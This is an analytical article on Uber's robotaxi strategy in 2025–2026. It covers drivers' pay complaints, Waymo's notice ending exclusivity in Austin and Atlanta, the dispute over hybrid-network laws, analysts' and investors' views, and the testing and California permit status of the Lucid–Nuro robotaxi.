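Uber depends on its human drivers, and some of them say the robotaxis in its app are already costing them money. In August 2026, the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union said drivers had reported lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo's service began there in June 2025. Citing Axios, Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that the union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 per ride to fund job training and other help for drivers. It also wants to ban robotaxis from picking up passengers at Atlanta's airport. Uber already leaves airport trips to human drivers, so the ban would protect them if that changed.

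The union's representative, Liza Ramsey, said the union had not collected hard data, but she pointed to widespread complaints and to screenshots of earnings that drivers share in a group chat. These are a reason to investigate, but they cannot show how much Waymo has affected pay. Drivers who earn less may be more likely to post, and their pay could also have fallen because more people started driving or Uber changed its rates.

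Uber's most relevant evidence comes from its November 2025 call, when Khosrowshahi said that hourly earnings for drivers in Austin, which then had the most AVs, had "outpaced the rest of the US". Uber's business in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta was also growing more than twice as fast as in the rest of the country. If robotaxis attract new customers, human drivers could have as much work as before. But Khosrowshahi said it was too soon to tell whether the AVs had caused the growth.

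Good hourly earnings in Austin also do not rule out losses in Atlanta. Average hourly earnings can hold steady while drivers work fewer hours or quit, and Austin had far fewer Waymos in 2025 than it does now. Uber could show the effect on drivers more clearly by publishing their total earnings, hours and waiting times in both cities from before the robotaxis arrived until now, with similar cities for comparison.

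The hybrid network itself could reduce drivers' income. In the imaginary city above, human drivers would work 2,800 hours a day before the robotaxis came and 800 afterwards, all at peak times. Unless demand grew, they would together lose 71% of their income, even if their hourly pay stayed the same. Uber would suffer too if so many drivers left that it could no longer find 200 for the peak. It therefore has a commercial reason to leave human drivers some of the work at quiet times, even if a robotaxi could do it more cheaply.

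For most drivers this is still some way off. Khosrowshahi said in August that AVs accounted for less than 0.5% of Uber's trips. In some countries Uber is instead short of drivers, and Szumski thinks this could force it to adopt AVs sooner than it would like. The effects are likely to appear first in the cities with the most robotaxis. In San Francisco, where drivers protested against Waymo in January 2026, human drivers still get every ride booked through Uber, but they will have to share those rides with robotaxis too once the Lucid service opens.

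Khosrowshahi has called lawmakers' concerns about job losses, safety and congestion "real". Yildirim reports that Uber opposes a Waymo-backed bill to allow robotaxis in Washington, D.C., arguing that it would displace human drivers. Uber has its own interest in the outcome, because the bill would let Waymo compete with it in a city where Uber's human drivers do not yet face robotaxis.

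## Waymo's case for dealing with riders directly

Uber's plans work best if robotaxi companies need its customers, but Waymo, the largest of those companies in the United States, would rather have its own. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, explained why in a November 2026 interview on Bloomberg's *The Circuit*. She credited Uber with connecting Waymo to many riders when Waymo lacked scale. But people who request a ride through Uber may get a Waymo or a human driver, which Mawakana called "a little bit of a crapshoot", according to EconoTimes. She said riders want one consistent app, Waymo values a direct relationship with them, and the company had heard feedback from customers in Austin and Atlanta.

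Uber's hybrid network sends whatever is available, so riders can't be sure whether they will get a Waymo or a human driver. This suits people who just want a ride but not those who want a Waymo, and it gets in the way of Waymo's marketing. Denning (2026), in *Robotaxi war is at full-throttle!*, writes that Waymo wants to build its own brand and a loyal customer base that downloads its app. A passenger who gets a Waymo on one trip and human drivers on the next four is more likely to become loyal to Uber. Uber could let riders request a Waymo, but it would have less freedom to decide which passengers get robotaxis. The riders who complain to Waymo are probably those who most wanted one, so their feedback is a poor guide to what other Uber customers think.

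Waymo also needs Uber's customers less than it did. Quartz put Waymo's paid rides at about 250,000 a week in the summer of 2025, and the number had doubled a year later. By July 2026 Waymo was operating in 11 American metropolitan areas without Uber, according to Popa. Austin and Atlanta had become exceptions. A regular Waymo customer from San Francisco visiting either city has to use Uber's app and may not be matched with a Waymo.

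Waymo would have more control over the service with its own app. Passengers in Austin and Atlanta may well blame Waymo for a dirty seat, although Uber is responsible for the cleaning. Another likely reason is that Waymo would not have to share the fare on trips booked directly, though it would have to attract those passengers itself.

### From the Atlanta launch to the notice

Waymo has not announced another city for the Uber app since Uber began offering Waymos in Atlanta in June 2025. It instead opened its own app in six more cities over the following year, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. Quartz reported in the summer of 2025 that analysts expected Waymo to sell rides directly when it reached Miami and Washington, D.C.

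Insurance Journal reports that Uber Eats deliveries in the Phoenix pilot ended in May 2025, a year before the rides. The agreement expired in May 2026, but the companies confirmed the split only on 29 June, after riders noticed that the cars had disappeared from Uber's app (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*). Waymo returned the cars to its own Phoenix fleet, which also carries public transit passengers and makes deliveries for DoorDash, a rival of Uber Eats.

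Waymo called the Phoenix programme "a productive pilot" in a statement to Bloomberg that Insurance Journal carried. Uber said it was preparing to offer another company's autonomous vehicles there, Babu reports in *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix*. In these statements, neither company said who had decided against renewing the agreement. The programme involved just over a dozen cars, so ending it had little effect on either company.

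Austin and Atlanta matter much more. On 24 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Waymo was considering ending the partnership. Uber then confirmed a narrower change. Waymo had given notice that it will open its own app in the two cities in January 2028, the earliest date the contract allows. Uber said the Waymos already on its network would stay there until at least May 2028, when the contract expires.

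The end of exclusivity also gives Uber more freedom. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it would "allow us to launch with other AV providers in those cities". This implies that the arrangement has restricted Uber too, and that Uber cannot offer other companies' robotaxis in Austin or Atlanta until Waymo's app opens there. From January 2028 Uber could send the Lucid to either city, where it would compete with Waymo for passengers while still offering Waymo's cars.

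The Road to Autonomy's *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber* raises the possibility that Waymo will withdraw its cars from Uber in January, months before the contract ends, or cut the number available. Uber's statement rules out a full withdrawal before May, but the companies have published few of the contract's terms, so it is unclear how many cars Waymo must keep on the app. The newsletter expects both cities to become Waymo-only eventually. Waymo has not ruled that out, but it plans to begin by offering direct bookings alongside Uber's, according to Vimal (2026), in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership*.

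### Why Waymo still works with Lyft

Waymo's model for Austin and Atlanta is Nashville, where it works with Lyft. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that riders there would first book through its own app and could use Lyft's as the service grew. Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive would manage the fleet. Fortune (2025) saw the deal as a sign that Waymo was trying not to get too close to any one company. Waymo had chosen the fleet company Moove for Miami and the car rental company Avis for Dallas.

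Lyft riders in Nashville can now get a Waymo through the Lyft app. The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville* reports that the Waymo and Lyft apps dispatch the same fleet there, whereas in Phoenix Waymo had set aside a small group of cars for Uber. Lyft riders choose an ordinary ride type and pay nothing extra if the app matches them with a robotaxi.

Lyft's customers therefore face much the same uncertainty that Mawakana criticised in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo can tolerate it in Nashville because anyone who wants to be sure of a Waymo can book through the Waymo app. Its main objection to the Uber arrangement seems to be the exclusivity, and the way Uber matches riders with cars would matter less if riders had another way to book.

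The Nashville deal also shows that Waymo has the stronger position. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, called the relationship with Waymo a "situationship", a word for a romance without commitment. Popa adds that Risher acknowledged Waymo's leverage, which comes from controlling the cars, the software and, increasingly, the relationship with riders. Waymo is happy to pay other companies to clean and charge its cars, and to take extra passengers from their apps, but it doesn't want to depend on those apps.

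### Complaints about each other's work

Uber's executives began criticising Waymo publicly well before the notice. In February 2026 Khosrowshahi said AVs had "enormous potential" but were not nearly as reliable as customers expect, according to Electrek's *Uber turns on Waymo as it pours $10B+ into owning robotaxi alternatives*. In April Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli, posted a video of what he called a "scary" encounter in San Francisco. It appeared to show a Waymo overtaking a bus in the wrong lane and squeezing between the bus and Neppalli's car.

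On an earnings call in May, Khosrowshahi listed power cuts, school zones and firefighters as situations that worried him. Denning notes that all three matched recent controversies about Waymo. He thinks it is fair to point out problems with robotaxis, but unusual for executives to criticize a partner's. The criticism could also hurt Uber, since it was asking customers in Austin and Atlanta to ride in Waymo's cars.

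Waymo complained privately about how clean its cars were in Austin and Atlanta and how Uber routed them, according to Vimal's summary of the Financial Times report. In May dozens of Waymos blocked a cul-de-sac in Atlanta, and the newspaper's unnamed sources blamed Uber. That is plausible because Uber dispatches the fleet, but Waymo's system does the driving, and only the companies' own records could settle which of them sent the cars there.

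Uber complained that Waymos suddenly became unavailable in bad weather and that the partnership had "unsustainable financial terms", Mandayam and Rooprai reported for Reuters. Uber also contacted Waymo in December 2025 after some of the cars in Austin drove past stopped school buses. Popa reports that Uber learned of these incidents from the news, not from Waymo.

Most of these complaints are about the part of the service that the other company runs. Uber can lose a customer when Waymo takes its cars off the road in a storm, and Waymo's reputation can suffer when a car is dirty. With its own app, Waymo could choose who looks after its cars and where they wait for passengers.

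Uber's complaint about money is hard to assess without the contract, but it suggests that Uber, like Waymo, was dissatisfied with the existing deal.

### The argument over hybrid networks

Uber and Waymo also disagree about whether the law should let a company offer robotaxis on a network that has no human drivers. In May 2026 Uber published *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy*, a policy paper that presents the hybrid network as the responsible way to introduce AVs. It covers the effects on workers, access for disabled people and service to all communities. According to Electrek, the paper argues that companies are putting robotaxis in wealthy neighbourhoods while neglecting cities such as Oakland, where Waymo already has permission to operate. Electrek counters that Waymo is trying to expand throughout the Bay Area, including Oakland.

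The dispute came to center on Washington, D.C., where Councilmember Charles Allen introduced a bill in May to let companies test robotaxis and sell rides in them without a safety operator, which current law does not allow. The newsletter Ride AI reports that operators would pay 15 cents a mile to fund public transport and worker retraining. The bill would also limit the number of robotaxis, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026).

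Uber told the council that the bill would give Waymo a de facto monopoly. It wanted the law to require a network in which robotaxis and human drivers share an app and riders can choose either. Uber's own service in Austin and Atlanta doesn't quite meet that description, since riders there can't specifically request a Waymo. The monopoly argument also goes too far. Waymo's head start might well let it dominate at first, but the bill would open the city to other robotaxi companies, such as Zoox, and Uber's partners could apply too.

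Uber's stronger arguments concern jobs and disabled passengers. Javi Correoso, who leads its American policy team, told the council that one robotaxi displaces roughly four human drivers. But by that ratio, the 35,000 Lucids Uber has on order would displace about 140,000 drivers, even in a network that also uses human drivers. At a hearing on 13 July, Waymo's representative conceded that robotaxis would eliminate jobs, but pointed out that other companies at the hearing already took a significant share of drivers' earnings. Waymo also admitted that it had not yet found a wheelchair-accessible vehicle that works with its sensors.

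Uber went further in New Jersey. Under one draft rule, robotaxis could provide no more than 15% of rides during a three-year period, and people would have to drive the rest, according to documents that Wired obtained, cited in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026). Uber's lobbyists wanted the rule to apply to every robotaxi operator during a pilot period, according to HCAMag's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

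Under the rule, Waymo would have to provide 8,500 rides with human drivers to offer 1,500 robotaxi rides a week, and it has no drivers. It could recruit thousands of them or, if the law allowed, put its cars on an app that already had enough drivers. Uber could easily comply, because human drivers still handle almost all its trips. Popa calls the proposal a gate that every rival would have to pass through. That is slightly too strong, since Lyft also has human drivers, but the rule would probably stop Waymo from offering rides only through its own app in New Jersey.

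Waymo says it doesn't object to hybrid networks in principle, only to laws that make one kind of network compulsory. It considers such laws unnecessary because its cars already operate alongside human-driven ride-hailing apps in several cities. This answers the concern about choice well, since people in San Francisco can use either Waymo or Uber, but it doesn't address the concern about jobs, because drivers can lose passengers to Waymo's cars whichever app the passengers use.

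Uber denies that it is "anti-AV or seeking to slow AV deployment". It says hybrid networks bring the technology to customers sooner and give politicians a practical way to manage the change. This argument has some merit, since AV bills have failed in at least seven states and unions have led much of the opposition. An Uber executive argues in Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) that the company won't get AVs into cities such as Boston or New York without facing the difficult issues. Robotaxis could reach New York sooner under a restrictive law than if unions defeat a permissive one.

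But Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, who has sometimes sided with Uber, told the Financial Times that pressure from Uber and labour had helped delay the next stages of the rollout. In August Khosrowshahi said robotaxis should spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI has, to avoid a similar backlash, as Yildirim reported. He was not calling for limits on existing services, but he was clearly willing to accept a gradual rollout, which would also give the Lucid and Uber's other new robotaxis time to catch up with Waymo.

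### Did Uber leave Waymo?

Electrek comes close to presenting the Lucid robotaxi as Uber's decision to leave Waymo. In its account, Uber became alarmed that Waymo might not need it and began paying for its own fleet. The Road to Autonomy gives the opposite account, that Waymo outgrew Uber and moved on.

The dates give some support to the idea that Uber acted first. It signed the Lucid contract on 16 July 2025, 22 days after its Atlanta service opened and about a year before Waymo's notice became public. A deal of that size usually takes months to negotiate, so Uber was probably working on it before the Atlanta service opened. Shortly before the announcement, The Road to Autonomy argued that Uber urgently needed to reduce its "Waymo risk" and predicted a deal with a carmaker and a self-driving company such as Nuro. In October 2025, Uber chose the Bay Area, which put it in what Bloomberg called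 "direct competition with Waymo".

Uber is preparing for Waymo to leave, but it has not left the partnership itself. The Lucid deal took nothing away from Waymo, and the Bay Area launch will not replace any Waymos. The number of Waymos on Uber in Austin more than tripled between the Atlanta launch and September 2026, and Uber says it wants to keep offering them.

Neither company has left the partnership, but the formal steps better support the view that Waymo moved away first. Waymo gave notice, and it had been opening cities without Uber for months. It had also kept San Francisco and Los Angeles for its own app from the start, so it was competing with Uber long before Uber ordered any Lucids. The notice ends the exclusivity, but Waymo may keep some cars on Uber after May 2028, as it does with Lyft.

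Both companies seem to have expected to compete all along. In 2015, Uber was trying to build its own driving system, and a presentation from Waymo, then Google's self-driving car project, included the question of what it would take to "consume all of Uber's profits in 2025". The Drive's *Uber and Waymo lawyers hurl accusations in opening statements* reports that the presentation came up at the 2018 trade-secrets trial. It is weak evidence of a plan, since companies put many ambitious questions on slides and Uber's lawyers had reason to draw attention to this one.

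The contract for Austin and Atlanta is better evidence. It allows Waymo to open its own app there in January 2028, about four months before the agreement expires. Unless the companies added that date later, they agreed to it before Uber's customers in Austin had taken any Waymo rides. Uber therefore had good reason to look for other suppliers even while the partnership was going well. Waymo could use Uber's customers to get started in two cities and still try to win them for itself later.

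## How the press and investors read Uber's move

Reporters covering the Lucid car tended to present it either as a challenge to Waymo or as progress for the companies building it. Investors focused more on what Uber would be worth if Waymo and Tesla sold rides without it.

### A challenge to Waymo

In October 2025, when Uber chose the Bay Area for the launch, Bloomberg presented the car as a direct competitor to Waymo's. Competition was still a distant prospect, because the first test cars had arrived only in September and people were driving them.

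The news agency AFP also emphasised the location in January. Its report, carried by Hürriyet Daily News as *Uber shows off its robotaxi heading for San Francisco* (2026), described San Francisco as "home turf" that Uber shares with Waymo, which is fair because Uber has its headquarters there. Mathrubhumi's *Uber takes on Waymo’s home turf with new Lucid–Nuro Robotaxi* (2026) repeated the sentence almost word for word, but its headline attributed the home turf to Waymo alone.

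Reuters mentioned Waymo only once, alongside Tesla, in a list of companies with large robotaxi plans. It called the unveiling "a key step toward commercial deployment" and explained that Lucid needed the work because demand for electric cars was slowing in the United States and the company was using up cash and building far more cars than it sold. The trade press also focused on progress. Vimal (2026), in *Lucid, Nuro and Uber advance robotaxi testing toward 2026 launch*, and Timmons (2026), in *Lucid, Nuro, and Uber unveil robotaxi at CES*, both led with the start of road tests, but Timmons added that the partners were joining a "marketshare battle".

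TechCrunch focused more on how Lucid would build the car, according to a January summary by The Rideshare Guy, a news site for ride-hailing drivers. Lucid's factory would install the self-driving equipment during assembly, while Waymo had to take finished Jaguars apart and reassemble them. TechCrunch also expected Uber to start with only about 100 cars, aimed at the expensive end of the market. The San Francisco Standard, cited in the same summary, put Waymo's fleet at 1,000. Uber was entering Waymo's market on a scale that posed little immediate threat.

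Other reports treated the car as Uber's return to a project it had abandoned. Gizmodo's *Uber’s Not Done With Self-Driving Cars Just Yet* called it an "Uber-designed version" of the Gravity, which overstates Uber's role in the design. The Rideshare Guy's summary dated the end of Uber's earlier programme to 2018, about two years too early.

### A hedge against relying on one supplier

Some investors took the more favourable view that Uber was protecting itself against dependence on any one robotaxi company. The investment bank Jefferies argued this in January 2026, while urging clients to buy Uber's shares. It said Uber's many partnerships created "an ecosystem that reduces reliance on any single provider".

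S&P Global gave a more practical reason in April. If Uber buys some of its own cars, it is less likely to run short of robotaxis when its partners can't or won't provide enough. S&P Global thought Uber could do this without vertical integration (taking over the stages of production that it now leaves to other companies). It acknowledged that growth would cost more than in ordinary ride-hailing, where Uber can sign up more drivers.

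The hedge is worth more if Uber has time to develop other suppliers before robotaxis take many of its passengers. Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at the bank Wells Fargo, thought Uber had that time. In March 2026 he described disruption from AVs as an issue for 2027 and beyond, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber Price Target Cut by Wells Fargo to $95* (2026). He lowered his price target, the level he expected the shares to reach, from $100 to $95, but still recommended them, arguing that investors were undervaluing Uber's existing rides and deliveries.

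Jefferies was even more confident about the near term, predicting that AVs would have "nearly zero impact on growth through 2027". It calculated that even if Waymo reached a million rides a week by the end of 2026, that would be only 1.2% of American ride-hailing and would slow Uber's bookings growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

Scott Devitt, then at the investment firm Wedbush, was much gloomier in the same month. Transport Topics' *Uber Faces Rising Pressure From Expanding AV Rivals* reports his estimate that about 40% of the bookings in Uber's rides business were most exposed to AVs. Rides now make up about half of Uber's total bookings, so that would be around a fifth of the total. Devitt thought investors were underestimating the effect on Uber's discounted cash flow value, which is the sum of the cash a company is expected to produce, with later years counting for less.

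Jefferies and Devitt could both be right, because they were looking at different periods. If a company's cash flow grows by 5% a year indefinitely and investors discount future cash at 10% a year, the first two years account for only about 9% of the company's value. So if Waymo took a large part of the market in the 2030s, Uber could be almost unharmed through 2027 and still be worth much less than its investors had thought.

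### A defence against being cut out

Other observers thought Uber was spending money because it feared disintermediation, in which a supplier reaches customers directly and cuts out the company in between. In the summer of 2025, Wedbush's analysts thought Uber's relationship with Waymo might be deteriorating, as both companies were finding other partners. Quartz's *Waymo and Uber are seeing other people* reports that the analysts pointed to Uber's deal with Lucid and to Waymo's decision, announced soon afterwards, to work with Avis in Dallas.

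In February, Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026) cited an autonomous-vehicle strategist who warned that Uber could lose its place between passengers and cars if Waymo and Tesla bypassed it and ran their own networks. Waymo had just raised $16 billion to expand. Khosrowshahi said robotaxis would instead be good for Uber's business.

The Road to Autonomy's *Uber’s Costly Pivot to Challenge Waymo’s Dominance* took the argument furthest, calling Uber's plans "an industrial pivot" and arguing that Uber needed its own cars because Waymo did not need Uber. The newsletter described Uber as turning from a high-margin software business into a fleet operator with heavy costs for charging, cleaning and insurance. It suggested that Uber might eventually spin off the fleet and its property as a separate company.

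That overstates how far Uber has moved. Fleet partners may own some of the Lucids, and human drivers still provide nearly all of Uber's rides. S&P Global says Uber has avoided vertical integration, but Uber could leave the manufacturing and software to others and still have billions of dollars tied up in cars.

As a hedge, Uber's own robotaxi would only have to strengthen the company's position while Waymo remains a partner, but as a defence it would have to work without Waymo. Waymo's notice in July made the defence more urgent. The Next Web's *Uber says it's building "the world's largest platform for autonomous vehicles"*, on the 5 August results, called Waymo the "nightmare scenario" because it showed that one company could own both the car and the customer.

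### Morningstar's view in November 2026

On 4 November 2026, Morningstar analyst Szumski kept his estimate of the fair value of an Uber share at $76. Morningstar had lowered it from $85 after Waymo's notice, according to The Motley Fool's *Is Waymo's Latest Announcement Bad News for Uber?*. Szumski considered the shares fairly valued, but rated the estimate's uncertainty "Very High".

Szumski would prefer Uber to work with AVs through asset-light partnerships, in which it earns money from rides without owning the cars. Waymo could supply robotaxis on those terms, since it has its own fleet and a rich parent company. But he thinks Waymo's launches without Uber make it more likely that Uber will have to finance AVs itself and keep them on its balance sheet. Smaller suppliers may have a good driving system but not the money to buy thousands of cars, a gap Uber is filling with the Lucid order,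 for example.

Szumski therefore objects to the cost of the remedy, but he doesn't argue that Uber should refuse to buy cars if it has no better way to get them. He is unsure how quickly Uber will introduce AVs, what form its deals will take and whether they will be profitable.

The $76 estimate also covers much more than robotaxis. Szumski's optimism about Uber's deliveries, where bookings had risen 22%, compared with 18% for rides, partly offset his worries about AVs. Morningstar's earlier cut of $9, or about 11%, is better evidence of how much Waymo's notice changed the firm's view.

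### Why sceptics think the Lucid is not enough

The most pessimistic analysts doubted that Uber had any good option. Melius, Conor Cunningham's firm, downgraded Uber from hold to sell on 5 January 2026, the day of the unveiling in Las Vegas. According to a summary by FMP (2026), a financial data service, Melius argued that Uber had the most to lose from new competition because it was the largest ride-hailing company, and that its returns could suffer whether it worked with AV companies or competed against them. A strong partner could demand more of each fare, while competing would require Uber to pay for cars and persuade passengers to choose them. Melius also thought Uber's shares only looked cheap, because their price depended on growth continuing with little harm from competitors.

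Ross Gerber, of the investment firm Gerber Kawasaki, also recommended selling. He told Bloomberg that Uber and its network of drivers might have a few more years before AVs did their full damage to the shares, but that Uber had "the most to lose from Tesla and Waymo".

Another objection was that Uber's new partners were too far behind. Harry Campbell of The Rideshare Guy told the San Francisco Standard in January that Waymo was "the only true robotaxi in town", although he could see that changing within a year or two. After Waymo's notice, Popa wrote that none of the companies Uber was backing operated at close to Waymo's scale. Several would not have cars on the road until late 2026 or later. Uber had also agreed to a deal worth more than $1 billion for up to 50,000 Rivian robotaxis, but that order doesn't make up for the lack of cars in the meantime.

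This argument is strong for the next year or two but weaker over a longer period, because Waymo was also small once and Uber doesn't need any one partner to match Waymo everywhere. Melius's argument is harder to answer because it would apply even if the Lucid worked well.

Most analysts nevertheless recommended the shares. In February, Bloomberg counted 51 buy ratings, 11 holds and one sell, which was Cunningham's. A later list on Google covered only 31 analysts and may have left out Cunningham. It showed 28 buys, three holds and no sells, with an average target of $102.88 when the price was $68.56. Devitt, who had moved to Rosenblatt Securities, now rated the shares a buy, with a target of $100. The list doesn't include a reason for his rating, but the shares had fallen since his warning in January.

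### What the share price can and cannot tell

Uber's share price fell on several days when robotaxis were in the news, but a one-day move is weak evidence about a strategy. Prices respond to how news differs from what investors expected, so even bad news may have little effect if they expected it. The price also reflects Uber's whole business, and other announcements often come on the same day.

On the morning of 4 November 2025, for example, Uber's shares were down about 7% after its third-quarter results. Smith (2025), in *Uber says ‘unpredictable’ issues involving ‘legal proceedings or governmental investigations’*, attributes the fall to disappointing profits and a cautious forecast. A $479 million charge for legal and regulatory matters had helped reduce operating income to $1.11 billion, below the $1.62 billion analysts expected. These had little to do with the Lucid robotaxi, whose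 Bay Area launch Uber had announced the week before.

A drop in Uber's shares in December 2025 is more clearly linked to Waymo. Asianet Newsable (2025) reports that the shares fell nearly 6%, the worst performance that day in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, after Waymo announced that its driverless rides had more than tripled in a year. Waymo also forecast a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

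Uber's shares fell by more than 1% on the day of the Las Vegas unveiling. FMP connects the fall with Melius's downgrade of the shares that same day, so the drop isn't clear evidence that investors disliked the Lucid.

Lucid's shares rose when Uber increased its order to 35,000 cars on 14 April 2026. *Lucid Surges 5% as Uber Ups Its Robotaxi Commitment to 35,000 Vehicles* (Moadel, 2026) puts the gain at 5%, although the prices it gives, $8.58 and $9.70, are 13% apart. Lucid also announced $750 million in new capital and a new chief executive that day, so the order's effect can't be separated from theirs. Nor does the rise show whether investors thought the order was good for Uber. Later that month, Uber's shares fell 3.7% in a week, after it disclosed an 11.5% stake in Lucid, according to *Uber Stock Is Down 9% in 2026* (Diaz, 2026).

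The fall in Uber's shares on 24 July is easier to interpret. They dropped by as much as 4.9% after the reports that Waymo might leave, and closed just under $66, their lowest level in more than a year. But the fall can't measure the full effect of losing Waymo. The Motley Fool argues that attentive investors had probably expected Waymo to look for a way out, so some of the damage may already have been in the price. The news also had a benefit for Uber, which would be free to offer other robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta.

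Uber's shares fell again on 5 August, by as much as 6%. The Next Web considers robotaxis the deeper worry, but lists several more immediate causes, including forecasts for bookings and profit that were slightly below what analysts wanted, and Chinese competitors that were hurting Uber's delivery business in Brazil. On the same day, Uber and Wayve received licences for supervised robotaxi rides in London, which might otherwise have helped the shares.

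Uber's shares rose on 4 November 2026, the day of its latest results. They traded at $71.26 that afternoon, up 4.4% from the opening, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.4% on Q3 2026 Earnings Report Day* (2026). That was about 7% above the $66.61 quoted by ABC Bourse, apparently the previous day's close. Investors had more to react to than Uber's forecast of more than 2,000 driverless cars by 2027. secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026) also lists a 30% rise in operating income and the departure of Uber's president, Jill Hazelbaker. The wider market also rose, with the S&P 500 gaining 1.6%.

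Uber's share price is more informative over longer periods. By the end of June 2026, the shares had fallen more than 18% in 12 months while the S&P 500 had gained 20%, according to Insurance Journal. TTNews reported that they had fallen after almost every announcement of a new Waymo service without Uber. This pattern suggests that investors fear Waymo. It doesn't show whether they think the Lucid is a good response, since the shares might have fallen further without it.

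### Predictions from the time of the unveiling

Some of the forecasts from the weeks around CES can now be checked, though several run beyond 2026.

| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Lucid service would open in 2026 (the companies) | Failed: the launch is now due in early 2027 |
| Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Uber would compete with robotaxis in San Francisco in 2026 (San Francisco Standard) | Failed for Uber, because of the same delay |
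| Uber would start with about 100 Lucids (TechCrunch) | Undecided: a little over 100 were in testing in November |
| Waymo would provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Waymo) | Undecided: it had passed 500,000 by the summer |
| More expansion by Waymo alone could hurt Uber's shares (Melius) | Borne out |
| Competition from AVs could reduce Uber's returns (Melius) | No clear sign so far |
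| AVs would barely affect Uber's growth through 2027 (Jefferies) | Holding so far, with a year to go |

Melius was right about how investors would react to Waymo, and Uber's shares fell below Melius's $73 target. Uber's business has so far done better than its shares. In the third quarter of 2026, its trips grew by 16% and its gross bookings by 20%, which fits Jefferies' forecast. But AVs still provide less than 0.5% of Uber's trips, too few to show how its profits would change if robotaxis became common.

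## Whether the Lucid and Nuro car can compete with Waymo

To compete with Waymo in the Bay Area, the Lucid has to drive well with nobody in the driver's seat, and Uber has to put enough of the cars on the road for passengers to notice them. In early December 2026, the driverless tests were less than two weeks old, and the companies' employees had not yet begun taking driverless rides. Waymo has charged for driverless rides in San Francisco since 2023.

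### A year of tests with someone at the wheel

In December 2025, three months after the first Lucids arrived, Nuro began testing its driving system in them on public roads, with a safety operator in each car. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) describes round-the-clock testing in the Bay Area and Houston. From April 2026, selected Uber employees could book a ride in San Francisco through the Uber app, again with an operator on board, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*.

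Nuro also tested the car without a driver on its closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and with road users who ignore the right of way. Engineers can repeat a dangerous situation there as often as they like, while on a public road they might wait months for one. In simulation they can vary it further, for example by changing when a pedestrian steps out. But they can only stage situations they have thought of or recorded, so they still need tests on real streets to find the ones they missed.

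In May, TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch* reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had cleared the Lucid for driverless tests by adding it to Nuro's existing driverless permit, but that Nuro was not quite ready to begin. Nuro began the tests on 24 November, more than six months later, so the DMV did not cause the delay.

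The wait may reflect caution as much as software problems, because one bad crash can end a robotaxi business. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and it never resumed its driverless service.

The November tests involve more than 100 Lucids in Mountain View and three neighbouring cities. Kothari reports that all of them have newer hardware and software than the cars in the earlier tests. The changes are presumably improvements, but they mean some of the past year's results come from a slightly different car. In Houston the cars still have safety operators, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

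Employees will ride next, and the companies plan to open the service to the public in the Bay Area in the first quarter of 2027, then expand to Houston. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Nuro, Lucid plan Houston robo-taxi rollout by 2027* put the Houston launch in mid-2027, but the companies chose that date when they still expected to open in the Bay Area in 2026. Maxwell, writing in November, gives only the year.

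### The permits the service still needs

Moon's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026), published in Engadget, described the cars as "almost ready to give rides to the public". Two California agencies must approve a robotaxi service before it can charge for rides. The DMV decides whether an autonomous vehicle may use public roads, first for tests and then for regular service. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers and decides whether they may charge a fare.

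California's DMV tightened its process for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Under the new rules, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for deployment, the department's term for regular service. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* puts the minimum for a car at 50,000 test miles in each phase. The company must also submit a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the department will review the case and may consult outside experts.

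The mileage requirement should not delay Nuro for long. If 100 Lucids each drove 100 miles a day without an operator, they would cover 50,000 miles in five days. The review of the safety case will probably take longer, because officials have to judge the argument that the car is safe.

The law firm Covington notes that the DMV's new rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged (*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The CPUC has two pilot programmes and two deployment programmes, one of each with a safety driver and one without. Companies may carry passengers in a pilot but may not charge them. To collect fares, a company needs a deployment permit from both agencies. For rides with no safety driver, the CPUC also requires a plan for protecting passengers (*Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*). During the driverless pilot, passengers must be able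 to reach a remote operator at any time.

| Permit | What it allows | Position of the Lucid |
|---|---|---|
| DMV testing with a driver | Road tests with a safety operator | Nuro has it |
| DMV driverless testing | Road tests with nobody in the driver's seat | Nuro has it, since spring 2026 |
| DMV deployment | Regular service on public roads | Still needed |
| CPUC drivered pilot | Free rides with a safety operator | Nuro has it, since May 2026 |
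| CPUC driverless pilot | Free rides without one | No approval reported |
| CPUC drivered deployment | Paid rides with a safety operator | No approval reported |
| CPUC driverless deployment | Paid rides without one | Still needed |

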